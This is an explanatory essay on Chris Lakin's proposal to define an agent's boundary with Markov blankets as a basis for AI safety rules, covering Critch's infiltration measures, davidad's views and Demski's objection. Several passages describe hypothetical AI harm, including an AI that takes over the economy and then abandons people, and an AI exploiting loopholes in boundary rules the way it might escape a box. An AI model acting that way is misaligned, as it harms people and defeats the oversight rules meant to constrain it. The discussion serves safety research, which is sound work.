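# Chris Lakin on Markov blankets as a definition of an agent's boundary

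## What is a Markov blanket, and why might it define an agent's boundary?

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates two other sets, so that someone who knows the values in the blanket learns nothing more about one side by looking at the other. The idea comes from statistics and from research on how computers can reason with probabilities. Starting in 2023, Chris Lakin, who also posts as Chipmonk, argued on LessWrong, a web forum where AI risk is a major topic, that a Markov blanket might define the boundary between an agent and its surroundings. An agent here is anything that takes in information and acts, such as a person, a bacterium, or perhaps a nation. Lakin organised two workshops on the subject in 2024, the second funded by a $40,000 grant.

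Lakin wanted the definition so that people could tell an AI system what it must not intrude on. Having the system do what people want would require someone to find out what they want, and a boundary might avoid this. In *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, Lakin gives the example of a bacterium. Respecting it would probably mean leaving its membrane intact, which doesn't require knowing its preferences. The idea came from Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher whose 2022 posts on boundaries supplied most of the technical material. Critch wanted to treat boundaries "as more fundamental than preferences".

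Critch's examples of boundaries, which Lakin reproduces on the forum's topic page, *Boundaries / Membranes [technical]* (2023), include a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a yard, a digital firewall and a national border. Each creates an approximate causal separation between an inside and an outside. Critch did not mean "boundary" to cover arbitrary rules or social norms that people set, but readers kept understanding it that way, so Lakin often called the same concept a "membrane".

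Lakin's May 2023 survey, *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, quotes an account of researcher David Dalrymple's AI safety plan. Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, hoped to express most of what an AI must never do as violations of Markov blankets. According to that account, the rule would protect people from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, which happens inside a person's blanket.

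### Conditional independence and Bayesian networks

The definition of a blanket rests on conditional independence. Pearl, Geiger and Verma (1989), in *Conditional Independence and Its Representations*, take three separate groups of variables, X, Y and Z, and call X and Y conditionally independent given Z when

P(x, y | z) = P(x | z) · P(y | z)

for all values x and y, and every z that has some chance of occurring. Put less formally, once you know Z, learning Y does not change what you should expect of X. A barometer reading is a fair guide to tomorrow's rain, but someone who already knows the air pressure gains nothing from looking at the barometer.

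A Bayesian network is a graph that records independences of this kind. Its nodes are variables, its arrows show which variables depend directly on which, and no chain of arrows leads back to its start. The computer scientist Judea Pearl set out the approach in his 1988 book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*. One builds a network by putting the variables in some order and going through them one at a time. For each variable, one finds a smallest set of earlier variables that makes all the other earlier ones irrelevant to it. These are its parents, and an arrow runs from each parent to the variable. If the order is chronological, one can think of the parents as direct causes, though Pearl and colleagues offer that as an analogy. The mathematics concerns only which variables are informative about which others.

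The Markov blanket of a node is a set of other variables that, once their values are known, make the node independent of everything outside the set. In a Bayesian network, a node's parents, its children and its children's other parents are always enough to form one. Suppose the season affects both whether it rains and whether the sprinkler runs, either of these can wet the garden path, and a wet path is slippery. The blanket of "rain" consists of the season (its parent), the wet path (its child) and the sprinkler (the child's other parent). The sprinkler is included because it is another possible cause of the wet path, so if the path is wet and the sprinkler was off, it very likely rained. Slipperiness is left out because it gives no further information about rain once you know whether the path is wet.

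To apply the definition to an agent, we replace the single node "rain" with everything inside the agent (V). The blanket is the agent's boundary (B), and the environment (E) is everything else. Two features of the definition will cause problems later. First, conditional independence is symmetric, so a blanket screens V from E exactly as it screens E from V, and the definition doesn't mark either side as the agent. Second, blankets aren't unique, because adding a redundant variable to a blanket produces a larger set that is also a blanket.

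### A coin, a copy and a leak

The smallest example has three variables. The environment E is a fair coin. The boundary B copies E correctly 90% of the time, and the inside V copies B correctly 90% of the time. V then matches E with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, because it matches when both copies are right and also when both are wrong.

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. H(p) is the uncertainty of a coin that lands heads with probability p, so a fair coin has H(0.5) = 1 bit. E and V share 1 − H(0.82), or about 0.32 bits, so the inside carries information about the outside.

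Now suppose we see that B is heads. V will be heads with probability 0.9, whether E was heads or tails. The conditional mutual information of E and V given B, meaning the number of bits we learn about one from the other when we already know B, is zero, so B is a Markov blanket.

Next, give V a way round. On 20% of occasions it ignores B and copies E directly, without error. If B is heads, V is now heads with probability 0.92 when E was heads but only 0.72 when E was tails, so the coin makes a difference for which the boundary does not account. The size of that difference is

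H(0.9) − [0.9 × H(0.92) + 0.1 × H(0.72)] ≈ 0.469 − 0.448 ≈ 0.02 bits.

Other sizes of leak give the following.

| How often V copies E directly | Bits E and V share | Bits they share once B is known |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.32 | 0 |
| 20% of the time | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| 50% of the time | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| Always | 1.00 | 0.47 |

The leak is only 0.02 bits even though a fifth of V's values bypass the boundary, because B agrees with E nine times in ten. In those cases, the direct route delivers only what B would have shown anyway. Conditional mutual information measures how much information the leak adds for someone who can already see the boundary, not how much damage it does.

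### How blankets came to mark off living things

Markov blankets make it easier to reason with many variables, but Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, used them in a theory of how living things persist. Under his theory, the free energy principle, they do so by minimising a measure of surprise, roughly the improbability of what their senses register. The original argument was that anything that failed to do this would disperse and cease to exist. In *Life as we know it*, Friston (2013) conceded that this was somewhat tautological and reversed it, arguing instead that any system will *appear* to minimise free energy and maintain itself if it has a Markov blanket and its behaviour settles into stable long-run averages.

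Friston argues that blankets arise because most of the relevant physical forces act over short distances. Parts of a system that are far apart cannot affect each other directly, so whatever lies between them forms a blanket. The surface of a cell may be one. According to Friston, a candle flame cannot have one because the gas streaming off it destroys any pattern of interactions almost at once. He also divides the blanket into sensory states, which pass influence from the outside to the inside, and active states, which pass it from the inside to the outside. Neither kind is directly influenced by the side it passes influence to.

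Friston simulated a "primordial soup" of 128 simple units that attracted and repelled their neighbours, to show that such an arrangement can arise by itself. He used an algorithm to pick the eight most interconnected units as the inside. The blanket, by the standard definition, was their parents, children and children's other parents. The eight units were close together, with the blanket units around them. Their internal activity predicted the movements of some units well outside the blanket. For five of the 82 external units, the predictions scored higher than the best score in a control run with time reversed. When Friston stopped the inner or the blanket units from influencing their neighbours, the structure fell apart.

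The simulation is good evidence that a blanket can coincide with something that looks like a cell. It is much weaker evidence that the soup contains one true boundary, because Friston chose the number eight, and he says explicitly that a system can have many blankets, with the blankets of cells nested inside those of organs and animals. Philosophers have raised a related objection, that researchers in this area treat a blanket as part of the world when it belongs to a model of the world.

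### Critch's approximate directed Markov blanket

Critch arrived at a very similar idea in a different way. In October 2022, Critch defined a living system as a part of the world whose boundary approximately separates its inside, called the viscera, from everything else. The boundary has active features, which direct influence outward, and passive features, which direct it inward. Together, the boundary and viscera make decisions that maintain this arrangement.

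The formal version starts with the entire world. Its state at time t, Wₜ, is a complete description of everything, and the states form a Markov chain, which means that the future depends on the past only through the present. (Critch knowingly leaves out relativity and quantum mechanics.) Each state then splits, with nothing lost and nothing counted twice, into four parts:

- the viscera, Vₜ
- the active boundary, Aₜ, which the viscera mainly control and which one can interpret as the system's actions
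- the passive boundary, Pₜ, which the environment mainly controls and which one can interpret as its perceptions
- the environment, Eₜ

These need not be regions of space, although it helps to imagine them that way.

This is a boundary because, from one moment to the next, no arrow runs from the environment to the viscera or the active boundary, and none runs from the viscera to the environment or the passive boundary. For example, a flash of light has to register in the eye before it can affect the brain, and a thought has to lead to movement or speech before it can affect anything in the room.

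No real organism is as tidy as that, so Critch measures how far each one falls short. Infiltration is the influence that gets in without passing through the boundary:

Infil(φ) = Agg Mut( (Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁) ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ )

Exfiltration is the reverse:

Exfil(φ) = Agg Mut( (Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁) ; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ )

Mut is conditional mutual information, the quantity that was 0.02 bits in the coin example, and φ is a probability distribution over possible histories of the world. The first formula measures how much the present environment tells us about the system's next internal state and next action if we already know its current internal state, actions and perceptions. Anything the system has already perceived and remembered does not count as a leak, because it is part of the current internal state.

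Agg combines the values for all times t ≥ 0 into one number. Critch allows an average, an average that discounts later times, or a maximum, and does not choose between them. The choice matters for detecting harm, because a single catastrophic breach in a long and otherwise undisturbed life barely raises a plain average but sets the maximum.

When both quantities are zero, the separation is perfect. Critch calls the general case an "approximate directed Markov blanket". It is approximate because it allows some leakage, and directed because it has separate channels in and out. The direction is his main addition to Pearl's notion. Scott Garrabrant, who had worked on a related formalism, replied that Critch's post had made clear how serious a mistake it was to treat the inside and the outside as interchangeable.

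Garrabrant was less happy with dividing the boundary into active and passive parts, since some features seem to be controlled by both sides or by neither. Critch suggested settling each case with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that divides credit among contributors. That yields a clean division, but as Garrabrant answered, the resulting categories are not obviously natural. Lakin's later version leaves the division out and uses a single boundary variable.

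The last part of the definition, about decisions, is the hardest. Critch defines a decision rule as a function that takes the viscera, actions and perceptions at one moment and returns probabilities for the viscera and actions at the next. Because the environment is not an input, the rule can describe a system perfectly only if the environment has no direct influence on what the system does next, meaning that infiltration is zero. Critch scores a rule by its error in predicting the system over a stretch of time. A low error means that the boundary held during that stretch and that the system did not act in ways that soon made the rule false of it. An animal that walks off a cliff fails the second condition. The score measures how well the rule describes the decisions, not how clever they are. A corresponding rule for the environment works when exfiltration is low and the surroundings are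 hospitable enough for the system to last.

This part also lets Critch separate crossing a boundary from violating it. For example, two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, might open their membranes to exchange DNA. The DNA crosses Bailey's boundary, but Critch sees no violation if Bailey's own decision rule is still operating and leads Bailey to open up. The formula for infiltration cannot make that distinction without the decision rule.

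Critch prefers this approach to a list of what people value because it uses only Shannon's information theory and Pearl's account of causation, so very different parties could agree on whether a boundary is intact without sharing any other preference. Critch also guessed that norms of respect for boundaries tend to emerge wherever living systems form colonies, but called this speculation that might one day become a theorem.

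Critch noted the close resemblance to Friston's work but did not build on it. Critch found Friston's writings "somewhat inscrutable" on what counts as a decision, an inference or an action, and so built the mathematics from scratch with Pearl's methods. Critch had already written a second draft before coming across a 2022 book in which Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston present a nearly identical diagram and call the separation a Markov blanket.

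Critch rejects the claim that living systems minimise free energy, for three reasons. First, many organisms settle for what is good enough and do not optimise anything. Second, organisms can bargain with each other to save energy and spend it on their own goals, which a theory of energy minimisation does not account for. Third, Critch thinks organisms more likely stay in existence because they tend to keep functioning as decision-makers than because they tend to avoid surprise.

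The second of these seems not to apply, at least to the 2013 paper, where free energy is a statistical bound on surprise, not fuel. The first is also weaker than it looks, because Friston claimed in that paper only that systems will appear to minimise free energy. The third is a real disagreement, and it matters for the use Lakin had in mind. If survival means keeping surprise low, a person whom an AI system kept in a perfectly predictable room might count as doing well. Critch's definition depends instead on whether the person still makes the decisions.

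## How did Lakin use Markov blankets to define harm to an agent?

Lakin defines boundary violations as "infiltration across human Markov blankets" in *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, a September 2023 post that Lakin calls largely a distillation of Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a*. Most of the post explains the definition one diagram at a time.

### Three chains and two missing arrows

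Lakin starts with a person alone, whose successive states form a Markov chain. The environment forms a second chain, and the boundary between them forms a third. Lakin says this boundary includes the person's skin, which is physical, and their "interpretation/cognition", which is informational.

Lakin then joins the chains. As in Critch's model, influence in either direction has to pass through the boundary, so arrows run both ways between the environment and the boundary, and both ways between the boundary and the person. If H is the human, B the boundary and E the environment, the model allows these influences from one moment to the next:

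- Hₜ₊₁ depends on Hₜ and Bₜ
- Bₜ₊₁ depends on Hₜ, Bₜ and Eₜ
- Eₜ₊₁ depends on Bₜ and Eₜ

The diagram has no arrow directly from the environment to the human, which would be infiltration, or from the human to the environment, which would be exfiltration. Lakin acknowledges that a little of both occurs in real people, so in practice a violation is a matter of degree.

Lakin counts only infiltration as a violation. Lakin likens exfiltration to a loss of privacy, in which someone reads your mind instead of hearing what you choose to tell them, and adds in a footnote that it would be nice to prevent this too, but that perhaps only the person concerned can do so. An AI system that worked out everything about a person without touching them would therefore not commit a violation, even though this knowledge would be very useful for manipulating them later.

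Lakin also merged Critch's active and passive boundaries into the single variable B, noting that a more thorough post would have kept them separate. The measure of infiltration then becomes Mut(Hₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Hₜ, Bₜ). The merger changes which acts are violations. If someone seizes your hand and forces it to sign a contract, this is infiltration under Critch's definition, because your hand is part of the active boundary, which the environment must not influence directly. Lakin's diagram allows the environment to influence the boundary, so the same act is not in itself a violation.

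Lakin's definition also leaves out Critch's decision rule, which separated crossing a boundary from violating it. This is a problem when someone consents to a crossing.

### Safety without preferences

Lakin stated the idea most boldly in a passage of the 2023 post, proposing that most, if not all, active harm from AI could be formally described as a forceful violation of the causal separation between people and their environment. Murder would violate a physical boundary, and mind control would violate an informational one. Lakin later cut the passage, considering it unnecessary and not the only way to use boundaries.

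The posts from early 2024 make more modest claims. In *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, Lakin observes that a bacterium survives only if its membrane stays intact, a nation stays sovereign only if nobody invades it, and a mind keeps its integrity only if it can resist manipulation. One definition of harm might cover all three cases, and an AI system could apply it without learning what the bacterium, nation or mind wants.

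Lakin (2024), in *Agent membranes and causal distance*, explains boundaries in terms of distance and calls it a common misunderstanding that they are just preferences. It is hard to shoot someone who is a thousand miles from everybody else. A membrane gives similar protection to an agent that cannot move away, by controlling what enters and leaves. Computer engineers protect files in a similar way when they let only certain processes read or change them and enforce the restriction with encryption.

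The case for the definition depends on what agents want, however. In the 2023 post, Lakin says infiltration is bad because people don't want their environment to control them directly, and a bacterium wants things to enter through its gates and ion channels. Establishing that agents generally want this is much easier than finding out what each one wants in particular, so the proposal keeps most of its advantage. But it still assumes one preference that some agents won't have.

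Lakin was aiming for "bare minimum safety" (the January post's phrase), not full alignment. People with intact membranes stay safe and keep control of what is inside, but the world outside may still go badly for them. Lakin also didn't think safety was only the absence of piercing, and asked readers for examples of harm without piercing.

### What davidad accepted

In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, a dialogue of February 2024, Lakin tried to find out whether davidad meant the same thing. A good deal depended on the answer, because davidad had, by Lakin's account, about £50 million from the UK government over three years for his safety plan. Lakin put four claims to him:

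- The boundaries that matter are those around beings with moral importance, mainly humans, and to some degree those of animals, plants, nations and institutions.
- Finding these boundaries and protecting them would achieve much of what people mean by "safety" in AI safety, but not all of it.
- This might really be possible, and Markov blankets are a natural way to find the boundaries.
- Some things, such as clean air and clean water, would need separate rules.

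Davidad accepted the claim about moral importance "to first order" and answered "agreed" to each of the others. He described his goal as formal rules against harming people, disrespecting their autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding them from cooperation. When Lakin set out an earlier version of the idea in May 2023, in *Boundaries for formalizing an MVP morality*, Davidad called it "my current best hope for deontic sufficiency". Deontic sufficiency is the hypothesis that a set of prohibitions that humans can understand would make human survival very likely if an AI system kept to them.

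Although davidad endorsed Markov blankets as a promising tool, the dialogue contains no argument that they will work. He also objected that the chains advance in steps of a single clock for the whole world, which he called "clearly inadequate". He preferred an ordering that records only which events causally precede others.

### Which harms pierce a membrane?

A commenter on the January post asked Lakin what "piercing" meant and listed seven cases. Davidad replied to all of them. He said that a boundary divides a causal model, not physical space, and then defined piercing in a way that looks quite different from Lakin's definition.

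The definition compares two models that divide the world into the same person, boundary and environment. In the restricted model, influence must pass through the boundary, while in the free model anything may influence anything. An action pierces the boundary if it makes the restricted model's prediction error, relative to the free model's, larger than it would have been without the action.

The two definitions are closely related. If both models are as accurate as possible and we score their predictions of the person's next state in bits, the difference between their scores is the conditional mutual information that measures infiltration. In the earlier coin example, that difference was the leak of about 0.02 bits. Davidad mainly adds a comparison with what would otherwise have happened.

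| Action | Does it pierce the boundary? | Davidad's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Distracting someone by speaking | Probably not | Speech arrives through the senses in the usual way |
| Destroying all of someone's food sources | Almost surely not | Separate rules must secure food and water |
| Withholding a cure from a dying person | Definitely not | An omission has no counterfactual impact |
| Enclosing an occupied house in concrete | Probably | People can normally walk to nearby streets |
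| Giving someone food they would have bought anyway | Probably not | They keep the usual control over whether to accept it |
| Offering a bad trade to someone who has just seen an ad | Definitely not | It exploits a tendency that the person offering the trade did not corrupt |
| Showing them the ad yourself | Maybe | It depends on whether the ad works on them in an ordinary way |

The verdict on concrete is hard to derive from the Markov blanket. The wall stops the person's body, and the person then sees and feels the wall, so every influence takes a permitted route. A restricted model that included the wall would predict the prisoner very well. Davidad bases his answer on a model of how people typically move about, which fails once someone walls them in. That is sensible to care about, but it relies on a standard of normal human life that the arrows do not contain.

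The definition leaves out harms such as starvation, in which a person lacks food but nothing has bypassed their skin. In the comments on *Protecting agent boundaries*, another post from January 2024, a reader argued that one could kill a person by emptying the local supermarkets, or wipe out humanity by blocking the sun, without interfering with anyone's boundary. Lakin replied that taking the food probably violates the farmer's boundary, though not the eater's, and that blocking the sun could be a violation.

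Lakin seems to have written a second reply to the seven cases, which suggests that destroying food might count as harm if membranes extend as far as property rights. The questioner objected that the food belongs to the farmer. Extending membranes this way therefore protects the owners of food, but people who own none can still starve. Davidad's approach of adding separate rules for food, water and a hospitable atmosphere is simpler, but it means that a boundary rule can't provide even minimum safety without them.

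A reader of *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* described a larger version of the problem. An AI system automates the entire economy, waits until people can no longer run it themselves, and then stops maintaining it. Everyone dies, although the system never intruded on anyone. The answer in the comments was that if the system had promised its support, breaking the promise would be a kind of theft. That may be so, but the protection would then come from the promise, which a Markov blanket can't represent.

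In what seems to be his reply, Lakin is stricter about distraction than davidad. He argues that people should usually become less distractible rather than blame others for distracting them, because if you let other people declare where their own boundaries lie, they can easily exploit you. He makes an exception for an air horn blown in someone's ear, because self-defence is not enough and society agrees to blame the person who blew it. Davidad would agree about the horn if the sound did damage or was too extreme for the senses to handle normally.

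Davidad thinks the concept is weak on psychological manipulation. An advertisement, however effective, reaches people through their eyes and ears, which is the permitted route. He would count an unprecedented "superstimulus" as piercing the boundary, but conceded that "the precedented patterns in advertising are already pretty bad". Lakin adds to the problem by placing interpretation in the boundary, because a message that changes how someone interprets the world then acts on the boundary, where outside influence is normal. A reader of the 2023 post made the general point that it is little comfort to know an attacker can hijack you only through the channels you expected.

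One additional safeguard Davidad proposed was to forbid autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with people at all. Human-level AI supervisors would reject any action that they could interpret as a meaningful message. A commenter thought the ban was unrealistic, saying that the USA, China and others were already using such systems as weapons in economic warfare. Davidad also proposed a criterion for deception, which would require treating people's mental states as beliefs about the world. He considered this treatment not entirely accurate.

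Lakin put more emphasis on defence. In the post on protecting boundaries, a sword stabs a cat only if there is a sword, the two collide, and the cat is not tough or quick enough to avoid injury, so one way to protect the cat is to strengthen it. For people facing manipulation, Lakin suggested an AI assistant that filters out potentially hostile information. This approach avoids having to decide whether an advertisement is a violation, but it leaves much of the burden of protection with the person under attack.

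### Viruses, poison and surgery

One commenter asked whether a virus violates a cell's boundary. Viruses generally don't break through the membrane, because the cell lets them in, much as it lets in nutrients. The commenter could not see how to distinguish viruses from nutrients without mentioning preferences.

Davidad's test can distinguish sugar from a virus because a model of a healthy cell keeps working after the cell absorbs sugar but fails once a virus has taken over the cell's machinery. The drawback is that the test defines a violation by what happens after something crosses the membrane, rather than by the crossing itself, and we have to decide in advance to model the healthy cell.

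Even a clear case of piercing gives little indication of how bad the harm is. *Boundary Violations vs Boundary Dissolution* (2024), which came out of the first workshop, compares injecting someone with harmless saline and with deadly poison. Without consent, both injections violate the person's boundary, but the poison destroys it permanently, and the post argues that preventing this destruction matters more. Infiltration is a quantity of information, so it doesn't directly indicate whether the agent will survive.

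Surgery is the opposite problem, a deep intrusion that the patient has asked for. Davidad said in the dialogue that an overzealous protector of boundaries would stop the surgeon's knife from puncturing the skin, and the patient could do nothing about it. He hoped that Critch's idea of "boundary protocols" would allow for consent, and thought it would be strictly better than his own version if it worked, but he did not see how to fill in the mathematics. In the comments on Lakin's survey, the answer to the same example was that consent removes the conflict here, though not in every case. That is plausible as ethics, but nothing in Lakin's diagram represents consent, whereas Critch at least tried to represent it with his decision rule.

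### Hurting Steve without touching Steve

Another commenter on the January post imagined an attacker who leaves the membrane alone. Bob wants to hurt Steve, whom he knew before anyone built an AI system that enforces membranes. He remembers enough to work out what kinds of minds Steve would care about. He has an AI create such minds and make them suffer, and Steve never finds out. Steve's actions and experiences don't change, so no prediction about the inside of the membrane gets worse, and Bob needed no private information.

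Whether this harms Steve depends on whether something can be bad for a person who never learns of it. It certainly harms the minds that Bob creates. If those minds have membranes that the rule also protects, the rule would forbid many ways of hurting them. The example is therefore a weaker objection to a rule that covers everyone than to one that covers only Steve.

The commenter's main argument was that even if people patch this loophole and every other one they find, a clever AI that wants to hurt Steve will find loopholes that no human would think of. The commenter compared this to trying to confine an AI in a box by sealing the gaps that humans can see. The commenter concluded that people must prevent the AI from wanting to hurt Steve in the first place, but allowed that membranes might still be useful against other dangers.

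Lakin later helped fund a longer version of this argument. In that version, Steve's membrane would have to cover the decision about which preferences concerning Steve the AI adopts. It could not cover everything Steve cares about, because two people may want incompatible things done with the same historical monument. This is a serious challenge to Lakin's original plan for a rule that worked without reference to preferences, because on this view the rule can be reliable against a hostile AI only if it also governs the AI's preferences.

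Another commenter suspected that no definition would succeed. If the membrane is narrow, it will be easy to torture or destroy the agent without piercing it. If it is wide enough to prevent that, people will pierce one another's membranes all the time, and "implied consent" will mostly determine what counts as harm. Someone correctly objected that this had not been shown for every possible membrane. Still, the cases above fit the pattern, since the starvation case pushed the membrane outwards to include property and the surgery case required consent.

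### Lakin's later use of the definition

Lakin continued to refer people to this work. *What is autonomy? Why boundaries are necessary*, from October 2024, links to both the Markov blanket post and the one on causal distance. In July 2025, Lakin commented on Eric Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, which proposes a superhuman AI system whose only job is to keep the peace between nations. Lakin pointed to the dialogue with davidad and to the broader effort to formalise safety and autonomy through boundaries, but did not revise the definition. In 2026, Lakin's list of their best posts on the subject, *Boundaries (membranes) for AI safety*, still included the September 2023 post.

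## Can a Markov blanket follow an agent that moves and changes?

Lakin's diagram assumes that we can tell, at every moment, which parts of the world are the person, the boundary and the environment. That is hard when the person can move around. In *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (2023), the AI safety researcher Abram Demski argued that a Markov blanket cannot follow such an agent. He credits the argument to Sam Eisenstat.

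### The grasshopper

Suppose a Bayesian network describes a stretch of physical space, with one variable for the contents of each small region at each moment. A Markov blanket is a fixed set of these variables. If an agent sits still or moves along a predictable path, we can choose the regions around its path and the blanket will fit. A fixed set is a problem when the agent's movements depend on what happens around it, which is true of almost everything we might call an agent.

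Lakin's account of the objection uses a grasshopper as the agent. The simplest version has three cells in a row and two moments. The grasshopper starts in the middle cell, then hops left or right with equal chance, depending on some stimulus. Enclosing it at the first moment is easy. At the second moment the middle cell is always empty, so we can leave it out, which leaves four choices of which cells to enclose.

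| Cells enclosed after the hop | If it hops left | If it hops right |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Misses the grasshopper | Misses the grasshopper |
| Left | Contains only the grasshopper | Contains only air |
| Right | Contains only air | Contains only the grasshopper |
| Both | Contains the grasshopper and an empty cell | Contains the grasshopper and an empty cell |

No choice encloses only the grasshopper in both cases. The problem is much larger for people. Someone can walk several miles in an hour, so a blanket certain to contain them would cover much of a town, and an assault on them in the street would happen entirely inside it.

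Demski calls it a mathematical error to wait until the grasshopper has hopped and then draw the blanket. Conditional independence is a property of the whole probability distribution, which covers both hops, so the blanket has to work for both. If we instead fill in the actual contents of every cell, nothing is uncertain any more, so learning about one cell can't change what we expect of another. Every set of cells then passes the test for a blanket, including sets that have nothing to do with the grasshopper.

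We could also build a model with a node for the grasshopper wherever it is, or a node for each of its neurons. Drawing the blanket is then easy, but Demski objects that we no longer need it, because whoever built the model must already have known what the grasshopper was. He is right if the purpose of the blanket is to find agents. But Lakin also wanted to measure how much influence bypasses the boundary, and that measurement is just as useful if we already know where the agent is.

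### A blanket that isn't a place

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, replied that Demski's notion of a blanket was too narrow. Wentworth called it a structural blanket, meaning a set of nodes that cuts the network in two. In general, a blanket can be any random variable that makes one group of variables independent of another, including a quantity calculated from many nodes. Demski's examples of such quantities were the temperature of the skin's surface and the light falling on it. We find their values by looking at whichever region the skin is in.

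This works for the grasshopper. Suppose a coin toss, independent of the hop, decides which of the two outer cells is sunny and which is shaded. The grasshopper's skin is warm if it lands in the sun, and its insides warm up only through its skin. Once we know the skin is warm, learning that the sun was on the left tells us nothing more about the insides. Skin temperature therefore separates the insides from the sunlight, and we don't have to name any cell.

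Demski accepted the reply, but Wentworth then defended part of the objection. He argued that if we know which function of the variables is the blanket, we presumably already know where the agent is, so the simplest version of the proposal is still incomplete. Demski disagreed, because knowing that skin temperature and the rest form a blanket does not tell you where the skin is. In the example above, a warm grasshopper is equally likely to be on the left or the right.

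Both seem to have a point. We can define skin temperature without knowing where the grasshopper is, but we need a rule that picks out its skin from any arrangement of the cells. Having that rule amounts to knowing how to recognise a grasshopper. In a comment on Lakin's post, Wentworth admitted to having no full answer for things that move, but still thought Markov blankets were "the right building block".

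### Do the arrows survive?

Demski reported that Eisenstat was "somewhat satisfied" by Wentworth's reply but thought it raised further questions. When a blanket consists of nodes in a causal network, the arrows show which parts of it carry influence inwards and which carry it outwards, but a quantity calculated from many nodes has no arrows of its own. Demski had aimed the post mainly at Critch, who needs to distinguish inputs from outputs, and Demski thought that distinction would be hard to recover.

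We could warm the grasshopper's skin by shining a lamp on it, moving the shade, or carrying the grasshopper to the sunny side. Carrying the grasshopper also changes what it can see and eat, so the effects of warming its skin depend on how we do it. *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?*, a LessWrong post, proposes that a variable is a good choice if changing it has the same effect however we make the change at the lower level.

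To fix this, a commenter on Demski's post suggested building a second, higher-level causal model and mapping the physical model's states to it. The map would have to be consistent, meaning that changing something in the physical model and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the change and then making it in the higher-level model. Skin temperature could then be a complicated function of every cell and still have causal arrows in the higher-level model.

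Researchers have worked out mathematics for such maps, but some of it does not fit a moving agent. *Abstracting Causal Models* describes one kind of map as likely to be the most useful in practice. In that kind, each high-level variable corresponds to its own group of low-level variables, and the groups do not overlap. The left-hand cell can't satisfy this, because it belongs to the grasshopper after one hop and to the environment after the other. The same paper defines looser kinds of map that might allow this. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* describes the lamp problem in a general form. Most existing definitions fail when interventions with different effects in the detailed model count as the same intervention in the simple one, and the paper offers a broader definition that permits such cases.

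Lakin's measure of infiltration has less trouble here than the diagram, because its formula, Mut(Hₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Hₜ, Bₜ), is statistical and can be calculated for any variables, including skin temperature. Its direction comes from time, since it measures whether the environment now helps to predict the person a moment later. Critch had also defined the boundary as a function of the state of the world. One commenter noted that such a function could return a string of ones and zeros marking which cells are currently part of the boundary. Demski suspected that this was equivalent to Wentworth's proposal.

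One thing can predict another without causing it, because a third factor may cause both. In Critch's model there is no third factor, because the inside, the boundary and the environment together make up the whole world. If knowing the environment still improves the prediction when we already know the other parts, the person's next state really does depend on the environment. Lakin's definition therefore works in theory, but an AI system would observe only a small part of the world. If gas leaks into a house and nobody measures it, a canary's collapse will help to predict the owner's, so the canary would wrongly appear to have crossed the owner's boundary.

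### How Lakin handled the objection

*Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* originally included the grasshopper objection as an imagined conversation between Lakin and Demski. Lakin drafted it after talking with Demski, then incorporated his comments on the draft. In the conversation, Demski knows of no other framework that would solve the problem. He rules out Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames and finite factored sets, and says that active inference, the theory of perception and action associated with Friston, contains the same mistake about blankets. But he sees no fundamental reason why the right mathematics can't exist, and would like a definition of "trying not to violate another agent's boundary".

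Lakin added, without giving names or reasons, that three other alignment researchers did not understand the criticism and disagreed with it "a lot". Demski published the argument as a separate post on 20 November 2023 but withdrew it in response to Wentworth. Lakin then moved the conversation from the main text to a comment, *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, and noted that this was "because Abram updated".

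That was a fair reading of Demski's post while its title included the label "no longer endorsed", which Lakin's note repeats. Demski later replaced the label with a narrower one, "Unless they're non-causal; see comments". On this later view, the argument still applies to blankets meant to fit a causal model, and Lakin explains the proposal with a causal diagram. Readers of Lakin's edited post therefore see the diagram without the most directly relevant objection, unless they read the comments.

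### Finding the variables

Another commenter on Lakin's post thought the grasshopper problem came from treating regions of space as fundamental. In the commenter's view, the best model of a grasshopper describes an object with properties such as its age, its hunger and its distance from light and shade. Hopping changes those properties but not the boundary. A reply asked how an AI system would locate these properties to begin with.

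Lakin's own suggestion was "perhaps" to use causal discovery, which means working out from data which variables affect which. The post points to *Discovering Agents*, a paper from the Causal Incentives group, which uses causal models to study AI systems. Lakin had asked a member of the group whether the method could find agents in the real world and got the impression "yeah possibly". That is weak support, and one reason for doubt is that the method starts from a high-level causal model, whose variables it classifies as decisions, utilities or chance events. *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?* objects that this takes the high-level variables as given, when all we really have is the low-level structure. For a trained AI system, that structure would be a graph of every computation in its training.

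The algorithm in Beck and Ramstead's *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) starts from small elements, such as points on a fuse, and labels each one at each moment as part of the object, the boundary or the environment. It assumes that a few hidden variables summarise what each part is doing, and that the object's variables and the environment's affect each other only through the boundary's variables. The algorithm then alternates between improving the labels and improving the estimates of the hidden variables. The number of possible blankets grows too quickly with the number of elements to search them all, so Beck and Ramstead look for the labelling that gives the simplest account of the whole system.

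Because the labels can change, the object can move through a stationary medium. Beck and Ramstead trained the algorithm on 200 simulated flames burning along a fuse, recording fuel, oxygen supply and temperature at 200 points. In the best solution, the "object" label moved along the fuse with the flame, with a boundary at its front and back, and disappeared when the flame went out. Friston had thought a flame could not have a blanket, and Beck and Ramstead attributed this view to the false assumption that blankets must stay still or always consist of the same matter.

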